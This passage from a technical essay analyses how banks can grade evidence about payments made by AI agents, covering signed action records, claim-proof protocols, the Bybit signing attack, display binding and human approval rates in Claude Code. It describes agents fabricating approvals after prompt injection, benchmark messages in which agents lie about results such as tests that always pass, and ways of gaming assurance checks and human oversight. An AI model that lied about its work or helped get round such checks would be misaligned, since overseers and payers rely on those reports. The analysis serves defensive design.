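The result also depends on who computes it. A verifier with an empty list of trusted keys still conforms to Toraman's profile, but it can't authenticate anything. Two banks with different keys or tables may correctly compute different levels for the same record. Each bank should store the table's version, the keys it used and the time of the check, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. The computed level can be meaningfully compared with the stated level of 4 only if the record names the table used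 to assign that 4.

A sufficient assurance level does not oblige the bank to pay. Toraman distinguishes whether a record is valid from whether it is sufficient for a purpose, but doesn't yet define the inputs or outputs of a program that judges sufficiency, so nobody can test such a program for conformance.

### Overclaims in the Agent Action Capsule

Mih builds this kind of recalculation into the Agent Action Capsule. In version 04 of the draft, from August 2026, every Capsule has an `assurance` object that makes several separate claims instead of stating one level:

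| Field | Values | What the strongest value requires |
|---|---|---|
| `attestation_mode` | self_attested, anchored | A valid log receipt for this Capsule, under a trusted log key |
| `effect_mode` | not_applicable, dispatched_unconfirmed, confirmed | The status "confirmed" and a hash of the response |
| `ledger_mode` | standalone, chained, anchored | An intact chain, and proof that an independent log contains the chain's root |
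| `cross_party_rung` (only for exchanges with another organisation) | unilateral_fallback, acknowledged_receipt, full_bilateral | A reference to a result that the other organisation signed |

Suppose the company sends the bank the wire's Capsule and the one before it, but no log receipt. The effect's status is "dispatched", and there is no hash of a response. The bank can confirm the link between the two Capsules and nothing more:

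```
                    stated       computed
attestation_mode    anchored     self_attested
effect_mode         confirmed    dispatched_unconfirmed
ledger_mode         anchored     chained
```

The three overclaims that the verifier reports don't prove that the company lied. The company has to write "anchored" before it registers the Capsule, because the identifier that goes into the log is a hash that covers the `assurance` object. If the log is down when the company tries to register, an honest company will have signed a claim that turned out to be false. The company may also have forgotten to send its log receipt, in which case the bank can ask for it and compute the assurance level again.

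Mih's list of checks counts some inconsistencies as failures, such as a "confirmed" effect with no response hash. It requires only that overclaims be reported, so the bank has to decide how an overclaim affects its willingness to pay.

If a verifier doesn't recognise the Capsule's label for who vouches for a payment, it must treat the label as no stronger than the sending software's own claim. Mih calls this rule "unknown never grades up". It prevents a company from improving its grade by inventing labels.

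#### The counterparty's own evidence

The field `cross_party_rung` covers evidence from the other organisation, here the bank, and would matter most to a court. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) describes the exchange that produces this evidence. The company signs its request, and the bank signs a statement of what it did about the request. Each then acknowledges receiving what the other signed, without necessarily agreeing with it.

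At "unilateral_fallback", the Capsule contains only the company's side of the exchange. At "acknowledged_receipt", the bank has signed to confirm that it received the request. At "full_bilateral", the bank has also signed a substantive result, such as a statement that it sent the money.

The verifier checks less than these definitions require. To compute the value, it looks for a well-formed hash of the bank's statement, a reference string that ties the two sides together, and a field called `substantive` set to true. It does not fetch the bank's statement or check the bank's signature. The company could therefore make up 64 hexadecimal characters, add a reference string and set the field to true, and the verifier would compute "full_bilateral" and find no overclaim.

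This is much weaker than the rule for "anchored", which requires a verified log receipt. A court should ask for the bank's signed statement and check it with an independently obtained key. Until it has done so, it should treat the exchange as one-sided. The July 2026 draft of the exchange doesn't specify an encoding for these statements, so different implementations may not be able to check each other's statements.

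Mih keeps this field separate from `attestation_mode` because countersigning and logging can occur in any combination. For example, the company and the bank might both sign an exchange that neither registers in a log, or the company might register a statement that nobody else signed.

The bilateral draft also allows an exchange to continue with a marker for reduced assurance, because many organisations can't produce these statements yet. An attacker would prefer reduced assurance to a refusal, so the bank must have an explicit policy before it accepts reduced assurance. If the hash in the request doesn't match the bank's own record of the action, the bank must deny the request rather than accept it with reduced assurance.

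None of the Capsule's four fields covers key custody, the platform or human approval, so the bank has to grade those three from other evidence. The flag for human involvement is outside the `assurance` object, and the calculation doesn't tie it to a co-signature.

### What moves an agent or a claim up

Farley defines four trust tiers for agents: unknown, signed-known, evidenced and privileged. In the draft's example, a signed-known agent asks to delete a database. The policy requires the privileged tier, so the gateway refuses and records both tiers.

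An agent becomes signed-known by presenting a signed manifest with its public key, and becomes evidenced by accumulating signed records of good behaviour. These records can include results of contests between agents. The draft's sample contest is in creative writing, which would be weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with payments. The operator makes an agent privileged by granting it elevated access. Farley doesn't require a track record first, so the company could give its payment agent the top tier on the agent's first day. The bank would learn from that tier only that the company trusts its own agent.

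*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) defines three tiers for the Agent Transfer Protocol. An agent qualifies for Tier 1, the highest, if its registrant proves control of an internet domain, if a transparency log contains its registration document, or if the registrant proves control of both a domain and a blockchain address. Tier 2 means that an organisation claims the agent without proof, and Tier 3 is for experiments.

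However, one of Hood's rules lets a stated tier override the evidence. A server must use the tier written in the agent's identity document even if the registration document gives a different one. If the company registered its agent at Tier 2 but declares Tier 1 in the identity document, a conforming server reports Tier 1 and omits the warning that verification is incomplete. A relying party may act on that report without opening either document. Elsewhere, Hood requires anyone who admits agents to a Tier 1 group to verify the tier through the declared method, and the bank should do the same.

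AGTP also gives an agent's behaviour a trust score between 0 and 1, which Hood keeps separate from the tier. A Tier 1 agent might score 0.30 and a Tier 2 agent 0.85. Each issuer chooses its own formula and may keep it secret, so the bank may be unable to recompute a score even though it can verify who signed it.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol for agents that have to act on what other agents tell them. The protocol grades claims instead of agents. In Ghosh's example, an agent asks for a $120 refund and says that a person approved it. The receiver needs evidence, because a prompt injection may have led the sender to make up the approval.

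Under PCM, a separate signing service records what each agent does. A record is T1 if the agent reports the result of its own tool call, and T2 if a trusted gateway or executor ran the call and reported the result. The verifier reads the tier from fields that the signing service sets, so an agent can't raise its tier by writing "T2" in its own report.

A claim can be proven, unproven or failed. Evidence that rests on the agent's word leaves the claim unproven, and a contradiction makes it fail. Some claims fail because of their wording. For example, a claim to have passed the test command `pytest || true` always fails, because that command reports success whether or not the tests pass. The sender can't change this result to "unproven" by leaving out the evidence.

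Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, 712 of which contained lies. The verifier rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. It marked all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven. The 10 accepted lies all cited real but outdated evidence, such as a test run that passed before the code changed. Ghosh's models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712 of the same lies.

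Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, and the rival protocols were built for other purposes, so the comparison probably overstates PCM's advantage. More important for the bank, the results assume that the signing service is honest. If the company runs that service, PCM protects the company from its agent, but the bank still has to trust the company to run the service honestly.

| Scheme | What it grades | What moves it up | Basis |
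|---|---|---|---|
| Farley's tiers | An agent | A signed manifest, then records of past behaviour, then a grant of access | Cryptographic evidence, track record and the operator's decision, in that order |
| AGTP's tiers | An agent's registration | Control of a domain, or an entry in a log | Cryptographic evidence, which the operator's declaration can override |
| PCM's T1 and T2 | The source of a result | A trusted gateway or executor reports it instead of the agent | Cryptographic evidence, plus trust in the signing service |

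### Why one ladder loses information

Suppose the wire transfer has two possible records, each with a valid signature and a log receipt. In record A, the agent ran on a fully attested platform with its signing key in hardware, but no person approved the payment. In record B, the company's key was in ordinary software and there is no platform evidence, but the controller co-signed the payment with a passkey.

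| | Custody | Platform | Log | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Record B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Record A is good evidence that the tested program prepared the payment, but if a fraudulent invoice misled that program, no person had a chance to stop the payment. Record B is good evidence that the controller's key signed this exact payment, but the company could have swapped the model, or a thief could have copied its signing key.

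Many designers would put these kinds of evidence on one ladder:

1. Signed
2. Logged
3. Attested platform
4. Human co-signed

The same evidence can rank record A above or below record B, depending on the rule used to compute the level. If a record's level is the highest rung it reaches, A gets 3 and B gets 4. If a record must also satisfy every lower rung, A still gets 3, but B gets 2 because it has no platform evidence.

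The underlying problem is that the grades form only a partial order. Record X is at least as strong as record Y if every grade of X is at least as high as the corresponding grade of Y:

```
X ≥ Y   if and only if   X[k] ≥ Y[k] for every kind of evidence k
```

By this definition neither A ≥ B nor B ≥ A holds, so A and B are incomparable. A ladder must rank one record above the other or put both on the same level, and either result hides the difference between them. Four columns with three possible grades each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so at least one level of a four-level ladder must contain 21 or more of them.

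Ranking human approval as the highest assurance level also makes it easy for the company to raise an action's level, because asking the controller to approve the action on a phone takes far less effort than moving the agent to attested servers.

#### Lowest grade, table or separate grades

One remedy is to use the lowest grade as the overall level. This is hard to game, because a strength in one area can't hide a weakness in another. Kroehl (2026) uses a similar rule in *Trust Without Trusting* to check whether a marketplace or consortium applied its own published admission rules. Five conditions must hold at once, because an attacker could meet any one alone, for instance by inventing enough participants.

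For the wire, though, the lowest grade is 0 for both A and B, the same as for a record with only a signature. The company would get no credit until it had improved everything.

An average has the opposite fault, because a strong platform can make up for a missing approval. Hood warns against simple averages of trust scores and recommends letting a low value for the most basic evidence lower the whole score.

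A table lets the bank state which combinations it accepts:

| Level | Custody | Platform | Log | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, by machine evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, by human approval | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are minimums, and every level also requires a valid signature. A and B both reach level 2, but with different evidence. If the bank passes on only the level number, the recipient still can't see that difference. But the table does show the bank's judgement that a co-signature provides about as much assurance as an attested machine. An auditor can challenge that judgement, and another bank could reasonably disagree with it.

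The verifier can also report the separate grades, which loses the least information and shows the company what to fix. Record A needs the controller's co-signature, which might take minutes. For Record B, the company has to prepare the payment again on an attested machine, since it can't produce fresh evidence about a finished run.

### Setting the required level before the action

The bank only has to compare each record with what this payment requires, so a partial order is enough and the bank doesn't have to decide whether A is better than B. If the bank writes its requirement as a list of minimum grades R, a record with grades G satisfies it when G ≥ R.

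*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) describes how to set the required assurance level before an action. The system gets a risk signal for the request, derives the required level from it, checks whether the evidence meets that level, and lets the action proceed only if it does. The draft lets whoever builds the system choose how to measure risk.

For actions by agents, the requirement is a degree of oversight. It ranges from letting the agent act alone, through having a person confirm a draft, to blocking the action until a person authorises it. The bank would have to translate these degrees into its own grades. For example, "block until a person authorises" might mean a minimum grade of 2 for human approval, but it doesn't determine the minimum grade for the platform.

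The draft also recommends recording what the system required as well as what it got. For the wire, the main fields might contain:

```
action_ref:          wire-1
risk_signal:         high (amount and payee rule, version 7)
domain:              agent action
assurance_required:  human authorisation before execution
assurance_outcome:   met (controller's co-signature)
pre_action:          true
```

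With both fields, an auditor can tell whether a payment had weak evidence because the policy required little or whether it breached the policy. The last line matters because a check that ran after the payment couldn't have stopped it.

#### Whoever labels the risk can lower the bar

Suppose the bank requires level 3 for any wire above $1 million to a new payee, and level 2 for smaller ones. If the company supplies the risk label, it can label a $2.4 million wire a routine supplier payment. It could also split the wire into three payments of $800,000, each needing only level 2. The verifier would compute every level correctly and find that every payment met its requirement.

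Zagarella recognises that an attacker who influences the risk signal or the type of action gets a weaker check without triggering a refusal. The draft advises protecting the source of the signal and watching for requirements that drift below those set for similar past actions.

The bank can do better by setting the requirement from facts it can see for itself, such as the amount, the payee's history and the day's running total. This would catch the three payments if they all went through one bank. The bank should let risk labels from the company raise the requirement but never lower it, and the same goes for the Capsule's field for how irreversible an action is, which the company also fills in.

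The draft also describes an optional rule under which failed checks immediately raise the required level by one, and only a sustained run of passes lowers it. This asymmetry is sensible because a missed fraud usually does more harm than some extra checking.

The trigger for raising the requirement is less clear. In one passage, a single failed check raises it, while in another it rises only when the share of passes falls below a lower threshold. If that threshold is 95% and one of the last 100 checks failed, the requirement rises under the first rule but not the second. A company could also bring the requirement down by running many easy checks. The draft has the controller confirm that nobody has tampered with the record of the checks, but this doesn't stop easy passes from counting.

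### Four versions of the wire record

The $2.4 million wire goes to a new payee, so the bank requires level 3. Suppose the company could present a bare record or a combined one, besides records A and B.

The bare record names the controller as the approver and includes a payee check from the company's subsidiary and a receipt from a log the company runs. The company's signature verifies, but all the other evidence comes from the company or its subsidiary, so the other grades stay at 0.

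The combined record has all the evidence from A and B. Its log receipt is valid, but no independent witness has signed the log's root, so the log grade is 1.

| Version | Custody | Platform | Log | Human approval | Stated level | Computed level | Meets level 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Record A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Record B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | No |
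| Combined record | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Yes |

Three of the four records list a higher assurance level than their evidence supports. The bare record's overstatement is the most serious because the company presented its own statements as independent evidence. Record B's level 4 may come from a scale that ranks human approval highest, so the company might have believed it was correct. The combined record's level is overstated by one, but the record still meets the requirement, and the bank could reasonably pay and ask about the log later.

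The combined record's assurance level also depends on where the controller's public key came from. If it came from a directory that only the approval vendor had signed, the co-signature counts only as the vendor's claim under Schrock's rules. The human approval grade then falls from 2 to 0, and the level from 3 to 2. A verifier that counts signatures without tracing their keys would miss this, because the co-signature itself is unchanged.

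### When a single level works

With a single level, the bank can write "level 3 or higher" into a contract, train its staff on four levels, and count how many payments fell short last month. A policy with separate minimums for five grades is harder to write and easier to get wrong.

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, makes a case for a few fixed levels in a related area. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a task. Metere gives each skill one of four levels:

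- Unverified: nobody has vouched for its behaviour. This is the default.
- Declared: a trusted signer has examined it and attests that it does only what its manifest lists.
- Tested: it has also passed an adversarial test.
- Formal: a tool has proved that its behaviour stays within the manifest.

The software that loads the skill rejects any level above what the signer has the authority to give. The level then determines which steps need human approval. A person must approve every irreversible step of an unverified skill, while the steps listed in a declared skill's manifest can go ahead without approval.

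Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous score because an agent might argue its way to more permission in small steps. A fixed level requires a definite decision that somebody can audit and revoke. This is a good argument against continuous scores, but it equally supports separate grades if each has only a few fixed values.

Metere's ladder works because all four levels measure how thoroughly somebody has checked what the skill does. A tested skill has everything a declared one has and more. The evidence about the wire isn't nested this way, since a co-signature doesn't include platform attestation. The meaning of a higher level also differs. In Metere's scheme it means that software asks people less often, while on a ladder with human approval at the top it means that a person was involved. A company that mixed the two scales could skip human approval for the payments it considered most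 in need of it.

The bank can reasonably use a single level for its own routine decisions, as long as it also keeps the grades used to compute it. For record A, it would store "level 2 under table version 7: signature 1, custody 2, platform 2, log 1, human approval 0". If the payment goes to court, the judge may care mainly about whether anyone at the company approved it, and can't tell that from the level alone.

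## Whether the signer saw the action that was signed

The best record of the $2.4 million wire includes the controller's signature over that exact payment. But the controller read a few lines of text on a screen, while the phone signed a 32-byte hash that no person can interpret. Separate pieces of software produced the text and the hash. If they started from different payments, the controller signed a payment that the screen never showed.

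Cryptographers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the content a person sees and the content the key signs mean the same thing. The requirement is older than software agents, because the meaning of a signed file depends partly on how a computer displays it. For example, a signed date of "03/04/2026" means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, but the signature verifies in both places.

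Passkeys make it easy to overlook a difference between the action the signer saw and the one that was signed. The phone's fingerprint prompt usually names the website and the account, not the payment. The payment details appear on a web page or in an app, and the phone signs the hash that the page or app supplies. Schrock, whose EMILIA draft uses passkeys this way, calls a mismatch between the displayed action and the signed one the most serious risk in the protocol.

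### Three valid signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer, and thieves took between $1.4 billion and just over $1.5 billion, according to published figures. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) cites a preliminary estimate of $6.3 billion for an attack on Binance in October 2026.

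Bybit kept the funds in a "cold" wallet, meaning one held offline. A program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the wallet and acted only with signatures from at least three authorised people. The signers reviewed each transaction on a web page supplied by another firm, Safe{Wallet}, and signed it with hardware devices. That day they meant to move funds to Bybit's online "hot" wallet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the difference between the page and the signed data:

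| | What the web page showed | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Type | An ordinary transfer | A delegated call, which runs another program's code with the wallet's authority |
| Destination | The correct address | A program that the attackers had prepared |
| Amount | The scheduled transfer | Zero |
| Effect | Moves some funds to the hot wallet | Gives the attackers control of the cold wallet |

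The signed transaction replaced the wallet's code, and the attackers then emptied the wallet without anyone else's approval. A limit on the size of transfers would not have stopped the signed transaction, because it moved no money.

The security firm Sygnia traced the attack to malicious code from Safe{Wallet}'s infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the attack to North Korea. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* confirms that the attackers obtained three valid signatures. Each signature would earn the top grade for human approval in the bank's table, because the approver's own key signed that exact action. A fourth signer would have added little protection if they had relied on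 the same web page.

The signers had a second chance to notice, because their hardware devices received the real transaction. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analytics firm Chainalysis says they approved it without checking the full details on those devices. Rivas and colleagues also say that the signers didn't check carefully, but they show that a check might have revealed little. Some devices could display only a hash. Better ones could display the fields, but the main differences were a 1 instead of a 0 for the operation type and a long string of unreadable data. Bybit had also approved a genuine delegated call in January, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it. It seems unwise to rely on people to catch such differences.

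### Generating the text from the signed action

Schrock's first remedy is to forbid the signing software from displaying a separately supplied description. If the approval service could send both a description and a hash, it could describe a $24,000 invoice and supply the hash of the $2.4 million wire. Under the draft, the software instead works from the action itself:

1. It receives the full action object, which lists the wire's details.
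2. It computes the action hash and rejects the request if the supplied hash is different.
3. It generates the text for the screen from the same action object.
4. It has the controller's key sign the context that contains the action hash.

For high-value payments, the company must also register the template that turns fields into text, and the policy hash must cover the template. A later change to the template, such as dropping the beneficiary, then changes the hash.

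The action object may contain only a salted hash of the beneficiary's account number, from which the controller couldn't identify the account. To display the real number, the signing software needs the same hidden values as the bank, although the draft doesn't explicitly require this.

These steps also assume that the signing software shows the action accurately, but at Bybit the page itself was malicious. Above a threshold set by the company, Schrock therefore requires a second display that the approval service doesn't control. For example, the bank could send the amount and the beneficiary to the controller's phone through its own app. This helps only if the bank takes these details from the payment it is about to make, because a copy of the service's description would repeat any false statement in it.

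Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a stricter version, in which signers recompute the transaction's hash on a separate secure computer and compare it byte by byte with the hash shown on the hardware device. This covers every field, including ones that a short message from the bank would leave out. But comparing 64 characters is tedious, and a person in a hurry may check only the first and last few.

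Generating text from the action also works only if the action's fields make sense to a reader. A wire has an amount and a beneficiary, but Bybit's wallet could run almost any operation, and the standard format for displaying its transactions doesn't decode one operation nested inside another. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, limited to the transfers Bybit needed, might have prevented the theft. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes the same problem across cryptocurrency wallets, whose users often can't work out the eventual effect of what they sign. Agents' actions vary just as widely. If an agent asks to run a 200-line script on a database, the approver may see the exact script and still not realize that line 140 deletes the customer records.

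### Putting the text under the signature

A rule about what software must display does not provide evidence that the software followed it. Schrock's draft once included the claim that a record proved the software had displayed the action faithfully. Arun Thallapelly, who has written a related draft, pointed out that nobody could check the display afterwards. Version 10 then dropped the claim and added an optional presentation-binding profile.

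Under the profile, the signing software hashes a record of the text it prepared and puts the result, the display hash, in the context that the controller signs. The bank receives the evidence about the text separately. It accepts one of three kinds:

- A structured record of what a mobile app presented, whose hash must equal the display hash.
- A display attestation, which is a statement signed with the signing software's own key. The bank generates the text again from the action, and both the text's hash and the action's hash must match the statement.
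- An OASNT token, the format in Thallapelly's draft.

Regenerating the text matters because a display hash can be correct even when the description it covers is false. If the page displayed "Pay $24,000" and hashed those words, the controller's signature would cover that hash along with the hash of the $2.4 million wire, and each hash would be correct for its own input. Schrock's short description of the mobile check mentions only comparing hashes, so a bank that uses the check should make sure it also compares the text with the action.

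If the evidence fails, the verifier must give one of three reasons:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| `display-unbound` | The bank requires evidence of the text, and the bundle contains none that it accepts |
| `display-mismatch` | The evidence is for a $24,000 payment, but the action is the $2.4 million wire |
| `display-untrusted` | The evidence is malformed, or its signature comes from a key the bank hasn't chosen to trust |

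The bank should refuse to pay in all three cases, but the follow-up differs. The first case may mean only that the controller has an old version of the app. A mismatch could mean an attack like the one on Bybit, or a formatting bug such as an extra comma in the amount. The bank and the signing software therefore have to agree on every character of the template, including its language.

The bank also has to ask who controls the signing software's key. If the approval service wrote the software and holds the key, the display attestation is only the service's own claim about what it showed the signer, and is as weak as any other self-attestation.

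### The OASNT token

Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, makes evidence of the text compulsory. The approver's phone displays the action, obtains approval and signs a short token, which contains:

- `adg`, the hash of the action
- `dsp`, the hash of the displayed text
- `rqf`, an optional hash of the exact web request that will carry out the action
- `int`, the phone's report on whether its software is intact: "clean", "compromised" or "unknown"
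- a number that the verifier accepts only once, and an expiry time, preferably within 120 seconds

The text follows a fixed pattern, with the action type on the first line and one parameter on each line below it. The draft's example is:

```
payment.transfer
amount: 100.00
payee: acct_9
```

The verifier builds this text from the payment it is about to make, hashes it and compares the result with `dsp`. It does the same for `adg`. In one of the draft's test cases, the action hash is correct but `dsp` is the hash of different text. A verifier that checked only the action hash would accept the token, while one that follows the draft refuses it.

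The fixed pattern also stops text inside a parameter from looking like a separate line. Suppose an agent adds a payment note that contains a line break followed by "amount: 24000.00". If the note were displayed as written, the text after the break would look like a second amount. The draft replaces the line break with the visible characters `\n`, so the false amount stays on the note's line.

However, the text depends only on the action, so anyone who knows the payment can compute the correct `dsp` without displaying anything. A malicious app could show the controller a $24,000 payment but sign the hash of the text for $2.4 million, and both hashes would match. The `dsp` check catches bugs, and attacks that change the action without also changing the text hash.

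Thallapelly relies on `int` to cover this risk but acknowledges that a fully compromised phone can report itself "clean". The token may also state one of three assurance levels:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| `software` | Software collected the approval, with no hardware-backed evidence about the key or the display |
| `platform-key` | Hardware holds the signing key, and the platform attests to it |
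| `attested-display` | The platform also attests to the integrity of the path that presented the text |

When the company enrols a phone, the enrolment service records the highest level the phone can support. If the token contains a higher level, the verifier uses the recorded one and should report the overclaim. But the draft's minimum enrolment checks cover only the key, not the display, so a bank that requires `attested-display` should ask what evidence supports it.

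OASNT accepts only ES256 signatures, because the secure hardware in iPhones doesn't support Ed25519. If ES256 has to be retired, the token will need a new version.

*OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026) proposes a similar record for OAuth. The access token would include signed evidence of what the user saw and how they responded.

### Payment rules and browser dialogs

The technical standards for the EU's payment services directive include a related requirement called dynamic linking. The code that authenticates an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either must invalidate it. The provider must also make the payer aware of both and protect the integrity of the information displayed.

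The display requirement is essential because linking alone would not have helped Bybit. Its signatures were already linked to one exact transaction, and changing a single byte would have invalidated them, but that transaction was the wrong one.

Syed and colleagues propose that software, rather than a person, should check that a transaction matches the customer's instruction before anyone signs it. An independent service first confirms the recipient, amount and currency with the customer and signs a record of them. After the exchange's servers build the transaction, separate software decodes the exact bytes to be signed, works out what they would do and compares this with the customer's instruction. It holds the transaction if any effect is unknown, and it doesn't allow a routine withdrawal to change a wallet's code, which is what the Bybit transaction did.

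In tests with invented transactions, their prototype rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 good ones. It did not decode real blockchain transactions, which is the difficult part. When the researchers compromised the service that confirms instructions, malicious requests passed, though a separate spending limit capped the losses. The approach therefore still depends on the accuracy of one screen, where the customer confirms the payment.

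Secure Payment Confirmation, a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), moves the payment confirmation screen into the browser. When a buyer pays at an online shop, the shop's page passes the payment details to the browser. The browser shows the payee, the amount and the card or account in its own dialog, and includes the same details in the data that the buyer's passkey signs. The bank compares the signed details with the payment it receives.

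A malicious page can request the wrong payment, but it can't make an uncompromised browser display one amount and sign another. The browser's dialog can show little else, though. It identifies the payee by name or web address, not by bank account number, so a fraudster's account under the supplier's name would look correct. It also can't describe actions other than payments, such as deleting a database.

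| Design | What the signature or code covers | Who controls the display |
|---|---|---|
| Schrock's basic record | The action | Whoever supplies the signing software |
| Schrock's record with a display attestation | The action and a hash of the text | Signing software whose key the bank trusts |
| OASNT | The action and a hash of the text | The app on the approver's phone |
| EU dynamic linking | The amount and the payee | The payment provider, under a legal duty to protect it |
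| Secure Payment Confirmation | The payee, the amount and the card or account | The browser |

### When the agent writes the explanation

Even an accurate display reproduces any error in what the agent proposed. If a fraudulent invoice leads the agent to put the wrong account number in the wire transfer, the controller sees that wrong number. The controller must recognise the error, and may ask the agent for an explanation.

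Schrock's draft lets the agent give its reason for asking. The reason must include one of six categories: irreversibility, magnitude, uncertainty, novelty, lack of authority or a policy rule. It can also include the rule that applied and a statement of up to 280 characters. The draft's example uses the category "magnitude" and the statement "Exceeds my single-action limit; new beneficiary."

The reason is part of the context, so the controller's signature covers it, and nobody can change it without invalidating the signature. If the controller later says that the request looked routine, an auditor can compare that claim with the recorded reason. But the signature doesn't prove that the reason is true or that the controller checked it. The draft also doesn't require a separate signature from the agent, so the record doesn't prove that the agent, rather than the approval service, wrote the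 reason.

Schrock therefore treats the statement as an untrusted claim. The signing software must show it as plain text without links, label it as unverified and keep it separate from the payment details. Every approver of the same wire must see the same reason, because otherwise the service could show the treasurer one reason and the controller another. Verifiers that support the field must flag differing reasons, but older ones will accept the signatures anyway. Software that applies the company's policy must never relax a requirement because of what the agent wrote.

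A true statement can still mislead under these rules. Suppose the amount and account number on the screen match the wire exactly, and the agent adds: "Final invoice under contract 311. New bank details came from the supplier's email address today. Discount ends at 18:00." All of this could be true even if a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The statement omits that nobody has telephoned the supplier, and the deadline discourages the controller from doing so. The agent may have had no intent to deceive and only summarised the thief's email.

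The category can mislead in the same way, because the agent must choose exactly one. The wire in Schrock's example is both large and to a new beneficiary. The category "magnitude" draws the controller's attention to the amount, but fraud is more likely to show in the account, which "novelty" would have highlighted.

OASNT has no field for a reason, which removes this risk but leaves the approver without an explanation. An agent may still be able to write "already approved by the finance director" in a payment note, which the phone would display as part of the action. The company could instead have ordinary software add facts from sources the agent can't edit, such as "first payment to this account" or "bank details changed today".

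### From the prepared text to the reader

A successful presentation check shows that trusted evidence ties a particular text to the signed action. Schrock and Thallapelly both state that the check doesn't show that the text reached the screen or that the approver understood it.

The text on the screen can differ from the text that was hashed. Another app might cover part of it, or a narrow window might cut off the end of the account number. OASNT's display format changes only backslashes and line breaks, so a payment note could still contain invisible characters that make a phone display the letters after them in reverse. The bank would hash the same characters and find a match, even though the controller saw the letters in a different order.

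Dedicated hardware with a protected screen would remove some of these risks. Bybit's signers had separate devices with their own screens, but a protected screen helps only if it shows something the signer can understand and the signer reads it.

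## Whether the signer judged the action

Even if the screen was accurate and the controller read every word on it before signing the $2.4 million wire, the payment could still be a fraud that a more careful person would have stopped. Mindburn, which recommends approval signatures for high-risk actions, concedes that a signature "proves what was approved, not that approval was wise".

To judge this wire well, the controller needs at least five things that no signature check can detect:

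- Attention: the controller has to be thinking about this payment, not the last one or the next meeting.
- Time: telephoning the supplier may take ten minutes, and the approval request expires after fifteen.
- Knowledge: a new account number looks odd only to somebody who knows that the supplier has used the same bank for years.
- Information that the agent didn't supply: if the invoice, the account number and the explanation all came through the agent, comparing them with one another won't expose a fraud.
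- Freedom to refuse: a controller who expects a reprimand for every late payment will approve doubtful ones.

Two well-known tendencies weaken the controller's judgment. People who answer many requests stop paying close attention to them (approval fatigue), and people accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias).

### How often people say yes to an agent

The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

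A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if only 1% of commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is more telling. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people engage more with a plan than with the hundredth command.

To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

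Anthropic ran this test to support its plan to replace most of the prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a controller with $2.4 million at stake might well do better. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% should concern a company that sends its controller forty requests a day.

Many users no longer approve each action. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users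 gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve each step.

Part of this shift may have little to do with trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code asks for approval before every action by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never liked. Stepping in later also works for code, because a programmer can usually restore it, but it works badly for a wire transfer, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

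Metere argues that if a system asks a person about every irreversible action, the person will end up approving actions without judging them. The Claude Code figures fit that argument. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that people who approve an agent's work all day get less practice at doing that work themselves, and so gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. They also warn that developers may train later models on users' approvals, including the careless ones, which would create a feedback loop.

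### Reviewing work that looks finished

A permission prompt gives the reviewer one line to judge. In two experiments, people had more to look at and more time, and still missed a lot.

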